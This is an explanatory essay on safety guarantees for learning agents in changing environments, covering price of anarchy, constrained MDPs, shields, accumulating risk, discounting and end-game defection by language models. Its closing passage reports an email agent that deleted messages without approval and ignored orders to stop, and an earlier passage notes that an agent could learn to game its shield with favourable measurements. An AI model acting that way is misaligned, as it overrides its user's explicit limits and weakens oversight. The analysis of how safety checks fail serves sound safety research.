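When a population keeps changing, researchers often study how well the group does as a whole instead of predicting what each player will do. One measure of this is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could arrange.

Suppose three drivers each choose between a route of two roads and a route of three, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each needs 2 minutes. The roads can overlap so that, when all three take their long routes, each driver has one road alone and shares each of the other two with one other driver. Each then needs 5 minutes. A driver who switches back to the short route shares one of its roads with two others and the other road with one, so the trip still takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Nobody gains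 by switching, so the drivers are stuck with a total of 15 minutes instead of 6.

The ratio here is 5/2, the highest possible in any game of this type where delay rises linearly with traffic. The proof considers the delay each driver would face after switching alone to the planner's route. Lykouris and colleagues use the known result that these delays add up to at most (5/3)P + (1/3)A, where P is the planner's total delay and A is the actual total. At an equilibrium no driver would gain by switching, so A ≤ (5/3)P + (1/3)A, which rearranges to A ≤ (5/2)P.

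This argument works without an equilibrium because it requires only that drivers would not have done much better by taking the planner's routes. Low regret guarantees this as long as those routes stay the same. When drivers come and go, the best plan keeps changing, and one newcomer can change the best route for everyone.

Lykouris and colleagues let each player leave with probability p after every round and let an adversary choose the replacement. They prove that the average total cost stays close to the usual bound if all the players learn with low adaptive regret, the game has a price-of-anarchy bound that rests on the kind of comparison just described, and there is a nearly optimal plan in which each player's part seldom changes. The plan is only a benchmark in the proof, so nobody has to compute or announce it.

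The argument that such plans exist uses techniques from differential privacy, a field that designs calculations whose results barely depend on any one person's data. When a plan is calculated this way, replacing one driver changes it very little.

In the road game, for any η above zero, the total cost over time is at most (5/2)(1 + η) times the planner's if p is small enough. As the number of players n grows, the permitted p shrinks only with powers of log n, so the guarantee can hold even when nearly a constant fraction of a very large population changes every round. A simpler argument, in which everyone starts learning afresh after each announced departure, would require p to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

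However, the limit on p also falls with the tenth power of the number of roads. For ten roads and a margin of 10%, it is below 10⁻¹⁹ even if every other factor in the formula is favourable and the constant C in the learning bound is 1. The theorem therefore gives no usable limit for even a small road network, though real drivers may well cope with far higher turnover than it allows. The same paper's result for auctions has a looser limit, which doesn't depend on the number of bidders but, with plausible values, still comes to around one departure per bidder in a billion rounds.

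The theorem bounds only the total, so it guarantees nothing to any individual participant. If 1,000 drivers could each have had a 10-minute trip, a ratio of 5/2 allows them a total of 25,000 minutes. Within that total, 990 of them could take 10 minutes each while the other ten take about 25 hours each. Each driver's own regret bound guarantees only that no single route would have been much better in the same traffic, and this guarantee is weak for short stays. When players leave at random, about one in ten leaves before a tenth of the average stay is over.

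The adversary can choose who the newcomers are and where they want to go, but not how they learn. A newcomer who tries to cause traffic jams breaks the first condition.

### Averages, floors and convergence

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, proved several guarantees for a single algorithm. Its regret against the best fixed choice stays near the square root of the number of rounds, however the payoffs change and whatever the opponent does. The paper guarantees closeness to equilibrium only if both players use the algorithm and the total change in the game grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

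The other results divide in much the same way. A bound on average regret compares a learner's performance in past rounds with that of the options it had, whereas convergence depends on how the game and the other players change next, and sometimes on details such as how the algorithm makes its forecast.

Like a computed floor, a learned one holds against any opponent, but only while the rules stay the same. Under that condition, the learner in an unknown Markov game can approach the minimax value. If payoffs change arbitrarily, no learner can be sure of averaging the minimax value of each round's game. For example, when a coin decides which option pays in each round, the value of every round's game is 1, but the learner averages a half.

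The usefulness of a guarantee about averages also depends on its benchmark. An earlier measure compared the players' total with the minimax value of all the payoff tables added together. Zhang and colleagues describe a game that is even for 500 rounds, after which one player can win a point in each of the next 500. Two players who follow the equilibrium in every round end up 500 points away from that benchmark, because the combined table has a minimax value of zero.

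For an agent that will face changing rules and unfamiliar players, a guarantee about its average result against a stated benchmark is therefore safer than a guarantee that it will settle into a particular behavior. But a learner can meet the benchmark guarantee and still do terribly in some rounds, or defect forever against tit-for-tat.

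## Safety limits enforced while the agent acts

When a single bad round can mean a crash, designers can limit harm separately from the reward. They usually model this as a constrained Markov decision process, which gives every step a cost as well as a reward. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit.

An expected cost is an average, so it can hide large risks on particular occasions. Suppose a robot has a quick route that earns 10 points on average but ends in a crash 10% of the time, and a slow route that earns 6 points and never ends in a crash. Each crash counts as a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. The best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which earns 8 points on average and leads to a crash on 5% of trips. But on the half of trips when the robot takes the quick route,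 its chance of crashing is 10%, twice what the limit seems to allow. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, note that the best policy in such problems usually involves chance.

A hard limit forbids particular actions in particular states, regardless of the average. Under a hard limit against crashes, the robot always takes the slow route and earns 2 fewer points per trip.

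### High scores and broken rules

Agents often break limits that their reward doesn't cover, even in the games they trained on. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and tests seven sets of trained agents, from five learning methods, on the ordinary versions of the games. Each agent played 30 runs from slightly different starts, and it satisfied a property only if no run broke it.

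All seven sets of agents broke 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 held for every set. Runs with higher rewards tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but no learning method reached a safety score of 50%.

Some of the properties were very demanding, such as scoring a strike with every ball in Bowling. Others were easy, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. A player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. All the agents did this, even though holding fire for a moment always prevents it.

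The researchers then added a program that, before each action, tried out possible sequences of moves in the game emulator and blocked any action that could not lead to a safe sequence. When the program looked five steps ahead, both kinds of agent they tested satisfied every property that needed only brief foresight. The agents' scores barely rose, which helps explain why training for reward had not fixed these faults.

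Looking ahead did much less for the other properties. For DQN, 26 of the 43 remained broken in every run. In Bowling, a ball misses the pins because of a throw made hundreds of frames earlier, and the number of sequences to check grows very quickly. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. (The program usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own choice first.)

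### How a shield decides

A component that blocks risky actions in this way is called a shield. The Atari shield could use the game itself, but a shield for a robot usually needs a model, which lists the world's possible states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

The designers compute the risks backwards from the bad states, each of which has a risk of 1. For any other state, they average the risks of the states each action may lead to and keep the lowest average. They repeat this until the numbers stop changing, which gives the lowest achievable risk from each state.

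A classical shield allows only actions that keep this risk at zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield never interferes with an agent that is already perfectly safe, and that its guarantee holds within the assumed model. But few real actions have a risk of exactly zero, so a classical shield may block almost every action. Designers therefore often allow a small total risk.

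Suppose a robot has to cross two icy patches, a slip on either counts as a failure, and the limit on total risk is 5%. The model gives a 2% chance of slipping on each patch, so the calculated total risk is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% and the shield allows the crossing. If the true chance is 10%, the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, nearly four times the limit. The shield still allows the crossing because it calculates the risk from the model's 2%. The crossing is within the limit only if the true chance of slipping on each patch is at most about 2.5%.

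Even with a perfect model, checking each action separately is not enough to keep total risk within a limit. A shield that allows any step with a risk of up to 3% would allow two such steps in a row, for a total risk of 5.9%. Heck and colleagues show that a common type of shield, which compares each action with the safest alternative, can exceed a total limit in this way.

A shield can avoid this by keeping a risk budget. The robot starts with 5%, and the first patch has a 2% risk. If the robot gets across, its remaining budget is 0.03/0.98, or about 3.1%. That allows another patch with a 2% risk, but not one with a 4% risk.

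Budgets are harder to manage when chance decides where the agent goes. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into one of two yards, each with a shortcut on which it falls 10% of the time. A robot that would use the shortcut in only one yard has a total risk of 5%, and one that would use it in both has a total risk of 10%. When the robot reaches one yard, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no shield of this kind can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe agent alone.

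In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) have the agent commit in advance to how it will divide its budget. Before the coin toss, the robot could assign 10% to the left yard and nothing to the right, which averages 5%. Under fairly mild assumptions, their shield then allows every safe policy and no unsafe one.

### Shields built from data

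Designers rarely know the probabilities in a model exactly, so they estimate them from tests. If the robot slips twice in 100 test crossings of a patch, the best single estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed a robust shield that uses the worst probabilities within such intervals. At 7% per patch, the total risk is 13.6%, so this shield blocks the crossing. If the robot slips 200 times in 10,000 tests, the top of the interval is about 2.3% and the total risk is 4.5%, so the shield allows the crossing.

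The researchers compared robust shields with shields based on single estimates in three small simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. When samples were few or moderate in number, the single-estimate shields often failed to meet the safety limit. The robust shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data. In one slippery version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that the researchers couldn't construct a robust shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

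The proof covers errors from having too few samples, but not changes in the world after the sampling. If the 10,000 tests took place in mild weather and a hard frost raises the chance of slipping to 10%, the robust shield still allows the crossing, at a true risk of 19%. The shield built from 100 tests would have blocked it, but only because its estimate of the chance of slipping was so uncertain. Collecting more data before conditions change can therefore make a robust shield more dangerous afterward.

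### When the model lacks an actor

A robust shield allows for some changes in how others behave. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat the unknown probabilities as chosen by an adversary, who can pick different ones at every step based on the whole history. If pedestrians in the model start walking faster, the guarantee still holds as long as the probabilities stay within the intervals.

But this adversary can't add a new state to the model. Like the minimum payoff a minimax strategy secures, the guarantee can fail when the opponent gains an option.

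Suppose a warehouse robot has a shield whose model contains shelves and people, and its camera software labels each aisle either "clear" or "person ahead". The company then brings in driverless forklifts. If the software labels an aisle with a forklift as "clear", the shield uses the risk for an empty aisle and lets the robot drive in. The shield's calculation gives no warning because its model doesn't include forklifts.

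Collecting more data beforehand would not have solved this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. If something never happens in 10,000 tests, by their method its probability could still be as high as 0.04%. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that every possible event has some minimum probability, so that a long enough test would probably reveal it. The forklifts' probability was zero during the tests and rose afterwards, so this assumption would not have helped even if it was correct during the tests.

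A designer can make the robot stop whenever it encounters something unfamiliar. This works only if the robot can recognise it as unfamiliar and if stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, but on a motorway it may cause a crash.

### Shields that adjust as they learn

Some newer shields update their models while the agent acts. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The stopping distance at speed v is v²/2b, where b is the braking rate, but the train's true response to the brakes is unknown. The shield starts with a pessimistic bound on that response and improves it using noisy measurements. At 30 metres per second, with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield must allow 900 metres for stopping. If measurements raise the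 guaranteed rate to 0.9, it must allow only 500 metres and can let the train run fast for longer.

The statistical tests can give wrong results, so the designers set a total allowed probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each test uses up part of it. The rules also stop the agent from making many measurements and keeping only the favourable ones. Otherwise, the agent could learn during training to get its shield to permit more actions this way.

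This guarantee requires an expert who writes a correct model and knows how noisy the measurements are. It also requires a safe fallback that is always available, which in the train example is full braking. The bounds on the train's brakes can only become less cautious over time. This makes sense if the brakes stay the same, but if they wore out, the old bounds would be too optimistic unless the expert had included wear in the model.

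Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tested safety limits that can become stricter again. A simulated car had to merge onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The system adjusted its limits on gaps and closing speeds to current and predicted traffic, and tightened them further if conditions seemed likely to change faster than the car could adapt. It also spread the remaining allowance for violations over the rest of the drive.

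The table gives averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes.

| Limits on the car | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations and reduced the reward by a third. Adaptive limits removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations (from 4.76 to 1.55) and reduced the reward by a further 8%. Most of the safety gain therefore came from having any limits at all, though the further reduction could matter a great deal if a violation can lead to a crash.

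The adaptive system also had the advantage of reading traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. Tomashevskiy says the method depends on detecting and predicting these conditions accurately, and on a safe action being available. The system described traffic only by density, aggressiveness and sensor noise, so it too had no way to represent a new kind of road user.

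### Margins that are right on average

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary. The shield estimates these properties from recent movements, predicts where each possible action would lead, and adds a safety margin for prediction errors. The researchers tested it with properties outside the training range and with more obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield gave a better balance of safety and reward than the six existing methods they compared it with.

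Ordinary conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of such a shield's margin. With 99 past errors and a target failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error will fall within this margin at least 95% of the time, provided that all 100 errors were equally likely to come in any order, which is not the case if the floor has just become slippery.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès dealt with such changes in their 2021 paper *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method adjusts the margin after every prediction. It keeps a working failure rate αₜ, which starts at the target α, and updates it by the rule

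αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A lower αₜ means a wider margin. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.95 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05.

The long-run miss rate approaches its target however the errors behave. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction can't miss. If αₜ reaches 1, the margin covers nothing and the next prediction counts as a miss. So αₜ never goes more than γ below 0 or above 1. Because each miss or success moves αₜ by a fixed amount, the number of misses can't get far from its target either. In this example, it stays within 0.96/0.01 = 96 of the target. Over 10,000 predictions, that means 404 to 596 misses, or roughly 4% to 6%.

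But many of those misses can happen in a row. If the predictions keep getting more accurate, there could be 1,900 successes in a row, which would raise αₜ from 5% to 100% and shrink the margin to nothing. If conditions then suddenly get worse, the next 106 predictions can all miss. The average miss rate would still be close to 5% (106 misses in 2,006 predictions, or 5.3%), but a car that makes ten predictions a second would have spent more than ten seconds without a reliable margin.

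A miss does not always cause an accident, since the error may be in a harmless direction. But the method can also maintain its average miss rate by making the margin so wide that no action passes the check. The shield from Kwon and colleagues then picks the action with the best safety score, even though that action failed the check. Their bound on the average violation rate accounts for these steps. If 2% of predictions miss and no action passes on 10% of steps, the bound is roughly 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 11.8%. They warn that people may trust such guarantees too much when conditions fall outside the method's assumptions.

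### Learning a limit that keeps changing

An agent without a model of what causes harm has to learn the costs of its actions by trying them, and those costs may change as it learns. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that when an adversary sets the costs, no algorithm can guarantee that in the long run it will both stay within the limit on average and do as well per round as the best policy chosen in hindsight that meets the limit on average.

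An example shows why. A delivery robot may cause at most 500 complaints in 1,000 days. For the first 500 days, each working day earns half a point and causes one complaint, while a day off earns nothing and causes none. After that, one of two things happens:

- Work stops causing complaints and still earns half a point a day. The best fixed policy in hindsight is to work every day, which earns 500 points.
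- Work still causes one complaint a day but now earns a full point. The best fixed policy is to work half the time, which earns 375 points.

The robot can't tell in advance which will happen. If it works all of the first 500 days and work then starts earning more points, it has already used up its allowed complaints and finishes with 250 points instead of 375. If it works only half of those days and complaints then stop, it finishes with 375 instead of 500. The best compromise is to work three-quarters of the first 500 days, which leaves it 62.5 points short in both cases. The shortfall grows in proportion to the total number of days, so the average loss per day never shrinks.

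One response is to compare the learner with a less demanding benchmark. Mannor and colleagues identify a lower level of reward that a learner can always approach. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark that must stay within the budget over every stretch of a certain length. If the stretches in the example are 100 days long, the benchmark can't be the policy of working every day, because that policy causes complaints at twice the permitted rate throughout the first half.

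Another response is to let the guarantee weaken as the environment changes more. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, prove that regret and total violations over T episodes can both be kept to the order of √T + C. C is the larger of two totals. The first adds up how far each episode's average rewards are from the fixed set of rewards that best matches the whole period, and the second does the same for costs.

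The table shows the bound per episode, (√T + C)/T, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

| Episodes (T) | √T | C | Bound per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.101 |

If C stays at 50, violations per episode shrink towards zero as T grows, but if C is always a tenth of T, the bound never falls below 0.1. This is consistent with the 2009 result, because an adversary can make C grow as fast as T.

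C can become large without an adversary. Suppose the cost of one action rises from 0 to 0.2 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there. No fixed cost matches both halves, and the mismatch adds up to 1,000. A single lasting change, such as a new traffic law, can therefore produce the third row of the table. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, so it allows for changes in what counts as harmful but not for changes in the effects of actions, such as when ice makes a car take longer to stop.

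Ding and Lavaei instead measure change by adding up the differences between consecutive episodes. A lasting change then counts only when it happens, and the probabilities of moving between states may change too. Their method must be given an upper bound on the total change in advance. In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023), Wei, Ghosh and colleagues removed that requirement from some of their algorithms and proved "zero constraint violation" once there are enough episodes. Their basic algorithm still needs the bound, and its guarantee requires more than 10⁴⁰ episodes even in a trivial problem where some policy can beat the safety limit by 0.1.

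The zero is also less reassuring because both papers let safe episodes cancel out dangerous ones. If the limit on the expected number of crashes is 0.05 per episode, one episode with a 95% chance of a crash and 18 with no risk give a total violation of zero. Ding and Lavaei defend this way of counting for problems such as energy supply, where a surplus on one day can make up for a shortage on another. Stradi and colleagues don't allow it, because avoiding a collision does not undo an earlier crash. By their count, the dangerous episode adds 0.9 to the total, and the safe episodes don't reduce it.

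## Safety without a final state

The number of violations per episode can shrink towards zero while the total keeps growing. If an agent breaks its limits √T times in T episodes, it commits 1,000 violations in the first million episodes and 10,000 in the first hundred million. That may be acceptable when a violation means a small fine, but when a single violation can kill somebody, people need to know how likely it is ever to happen, which in an open setting means over a run with no fixed end.

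### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose the probability of disaster at each step is p, given that none has happened yet. The probability of a disaster within n steps is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for p = 1/10,000.

| Steps | Probability of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A robot that makes one decision a second gets through 100,000 steps in 28 hours.

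Lowering p, the chance of a disaster at each step, delays the problem without removing it. To keep the risk over 100,000 steps to 1%, p has to be about 1 in 10 million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million steps without a disaster, with the same rules and players throughout.

When there is no last step, whether an agent can avoid failure forever depends on the sum of the risks at each step. The chance of ever failing can't exceed that sum. If the sum is infinite, the agent is certain to fail eventually. If it is finite, and failure isn't certain at any single step, the agent has some chance of never failing.

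A constant daily risk adds up to infinity over time, and so do some risks that shrink. If the risk on day k is 1/k from day 2 onwards, the chance of surviving through day N is 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. If the risk is 1/k² instead, the chance of surviving never drops below one half.

To keep its lifetime risk bounded, an agent must therefore either keep improving fast enough forever or reach an absorbing safe state, one that it never leaves and in which nothing can go wrong. Switching a robot off for good after 1,000 steps would put it in such a state. If its risk until then were 1 in 10,000 per step, its lifetime risk would stay at 9.5%.

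Endless improvement is hard to promise in an open setting because each change can raise the risk again. If a new rule or kind of player arrives every year, and each brings a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk reaches about 40% in 50 years, however well the agent has learned to handle the earlier changes. Assurances usually avoid this problem by covering only a fixed period. For example, the fictional safety case for a coding agent allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in three months. If somebody could establish that limit every quarter, the risk over ten years would be at most 0.4%, but they would have to establish it 40 times, each time for the conditions in that quarter.

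### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

The same arithmetic applies to a long task if any mistake ruins it. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), even small error rates compound this way, until agents that reliably do short tasks fail at nearly all long ones. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who thinks a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If every error were fatal, such a system would finish 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its jobs. But agents can often notice an error and fix it, so their risk of failure may change as they work.

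Researchers often summarise an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis that this risk is constant.

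Later analyses fitted a curve in which the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^κ, where h is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, the risk of failure at each moment stays constant during the task, and if κ is lower, the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. With a κ of 0.6 instead of 1, the agent with the one-hour horizon would complete 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%, but only 74% of 15-minute tasks instead of 84%.

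The same paper argues that these curves can't show whether the risk falls during a task, because they mix different tasks together. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It never fails at 50 of them, and at each of the others it has a 50% chance of failing in every hour. In the first hour it fails at about 25 of the 100 tasks (25%), and in the third hour at about 6 of the remaining 62 (10%). The failure rate falls because the hard tasks drop out, even though the risk hasn't changed for any task. Running the same task many times can show whether the risk falls within that task.

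Even a real decline of this form would be too slow to bound lifetime risk, because the success rate still goes to zero as t grows.

### What a reset hides

Suppose a tester runs the agent with the 1 in 10,000 risk for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. About ten episodes fail, and the tester reports a 99% success rate. The same 100,000 steps in one unbroken run would almost certainly include a disaster, and the agent might be unable to continue or would have to deal with the aftermath.

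Resets undo effects that are irreversible in ordinary use. In a test mailbox, the tester can restore every deleted message before the next episode. Resets also undo minor effects. If a robot leaves a fire door open once in 100 episodes and the reset closes it, the door is open for only part of that episode. Without resets, the door stays open until somebody notices.

Resets also refill supplies. An agent that repairs servers from a stock of ten spare disks can pass any number of tests that each begin with ten spares and call for one repair. In actual use, without resets, it runs out of disks after the tenth repair.

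Memory is the opposite case, because a reset empties it, while an agent in long use accumulates notes, some of which stop being true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of agents whose memory only grew. Once earlier facts had reversed, these agents did worse than agents with no memory. Deleting the entries that newer facts contradicted kept them accurate. A tester who starts every episode with an empty memory can't find this problem.

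Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore define safety as varying over time. They call an output acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what an observer knows now, is at most a threshold ε. Meeting that threshold at one date doesn't show that later outputs will meet it, especially if the agent rewrites itself.

### How far ahead a value counts

Mathematicians often handle endless games by discounting future rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full value. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, even if the game never ends. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the game has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step, so a γ of 0.99 means the game lasts about 100 steps on average, and a γ of 0.999 means about 1,000.

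Discounting future rewards in effect gives the task an end, which the real setting may not have. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its full weight, so an agent trained with that factor has almost no reason to avoid it. With a factor of 0.999, the same disaster counts for 37%.

A higher γ takes the distant future seriously, but it also makes errors in a model more expensive. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the standard result on this, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Suppose the same policy runs in the real environment and in a model of it. Let r be the model's largest error in expected reward. Let d be its largest error in dynamics, found by adding up the differences between the true and the modelled probabilities of every possible next state. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state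 it, the policy's total values in the two differ by at most

r/(1 − γ) + γd/(2(1 − γ)²).

When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the reward term grows tenfold and the dynamics term grows about a hundredfold, from 4,950d to 499,500d. The dynamics term grows faster because one wrong transition can affect every later reward.

The largest possible total also grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Relative to that total, the reward term stays the same and the dynamics term grows about tenfold. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) makes this easier to see by writing the dynamics term as the largest total multiplied by γd/(2(1 − γ)). To keep the same relative accuracy, the designer needs a model with about a tenth of the dynamics error.

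Lobel and Parr also show that the lemma is too pessimistic for long horizons, because its proof can count the same lost probability more than once. Their replacement bound never exceeds the largest total, and no smaller bound would be correct. The table compares the two bounds for a model with perfect rewards and d = 0.002.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total value | 100 | 1,000 |
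| Possible error, simulation lemma | 9.9 | 999 |
| Possible error, Lobel and Parr's bound | 9.0 | 500 |

In the worst case behind their bound, the agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a trap, a state that it can't leave and where it earns nothing. The agent falls in with probability 0.001 per step, but the model leaves out the trap. When the game lasts about 100 steps, the agent usually finishes before it falls in. When it lasts about 1,000, the agent earns only half the total that the model predicts.

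An agent that chooses the best policy for the wrong model can lose up to twice as much value as these bounds allow for a fixed policy, which at 0.999 is nearly all of the value. The lemma also assumes that the model has the same states and actions as reality, so it does not cover the forklifts missing from the warehouse robot's model.

### When the players know which round is last

A final round also affects how agents treat each other. The prisoner's dilemma is again an example. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players know they will play exactly ten rounds.

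In round ten, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, and it can't be punished later because no rounds remain, so both players defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each instead of 30.

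If nobody knows which round is last, the argument has no round to start from. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability c, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/(1 − c) points. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + c/(1 − c). Cooperating earns at least as much when c is one half or more.

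Cooperation is only one of many possible results. Under the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a general form in 1986, any combination of average payoffs that the game makes possible can be an equilibrium outcome if each player gets more than they could secure alone and another round is likely enough. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further mild condition.

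Some of these equilibria are undesirable. One player might cooperate in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, with any departure punished by permanent defection. The first player averages 1.5 points per round and the second averages 4. Neither gains by breaking the pattern if there is at least an 85% chance of another round. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the chance of another round, and so is a lasting cartel in many pricing games. Removing the last round therefore makes good conduct possible but does not guarantee it, and an agent that reaches a good equilibrium with familiar partners may not do so with unfamiliar ones.

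### Do language models defect at the end?

Jung, Oh and colleagues (*SODE*, 2026) looked for backward induction in five small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They put five copies of a model in a group and had every pair play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, with instructions stating that it would last exactly ten rounds. The players then met again in new matches, without knowing who was who, and saw anonymous records of earlier matches. The researchers recorded the round in which each player first defected.

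People in such experiments tend to cooperate early and defect late, and with practice they start defecting earlier. The models did not reliably follow this pattern. Some defected early, and some switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

This doesn't mean that the models were more trustworthy than people, because an agent that defects in round two leaves little cooperation to collapse in round ten. In another part of the study, Qwen3-8B's written reasoning showed that it often defected because it treated each round as the only one. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. When the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the best total, Qwen3-8B cooperated more and defected later. Llama-3.1-8B changed much less.

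Stronger models differ sharply in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models the number of rounds in a range of games. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% in the first round to 57% in the tenth, while people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a final round. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

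The strongest models played only against scripted strategies, once in each combination, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the scripts defect a lot, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperates with a player who has just defected, which probably explains part of its decline. Gemini's sudden drop to zero, which a tester who watched only nine rounds would have missed, is much harder to explain by anything other than the last round.

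Hiding the end can remove this incentive. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know they would play 15 rounds were still cooperating about 90% of the time at the end. The paper's first version compared their play with the prediction for a known last round, but a correction withdrew that comparison. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that small Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a shared pool when the game had no fixed end. But they didn't contribute less when the instructions marked a round as the last, so they seem to have responded to the kind of game rather than the number of rounds left.

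An assurance of cooperation should therefore specify what the agent knows about the end of the interaction. Deployed agents can learn that an interaction will end at any time, for instance from an email about a contract that won't be renewed.

### Long runs and lost instructions

Long runs can also go wrong even when incentives stay the same. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language-model agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went wrong, typically after the agent misread its situation, for example by believing an order had already arrived. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that runs could exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and that agents rarely recovered from such failures. Good and bad runs of the same model differed widely, so a good average profit could hide the failures. The models dated from early 2025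 or before, and newer ones may fail less often.

The breakdowns had no clear link to how full the agent's memory was, but memory seems to have caused a well-known failure in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent to her email through OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer. According to her account, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox (for weeks, according to Goldman). On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages and ignored several orders to stop, and she ran to the computer to stop it.

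Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the history by replacing it with a summary, and in this case the summary left out her instruction. The small inbox may never have triggered compaction, in which case weeks of success on it were no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

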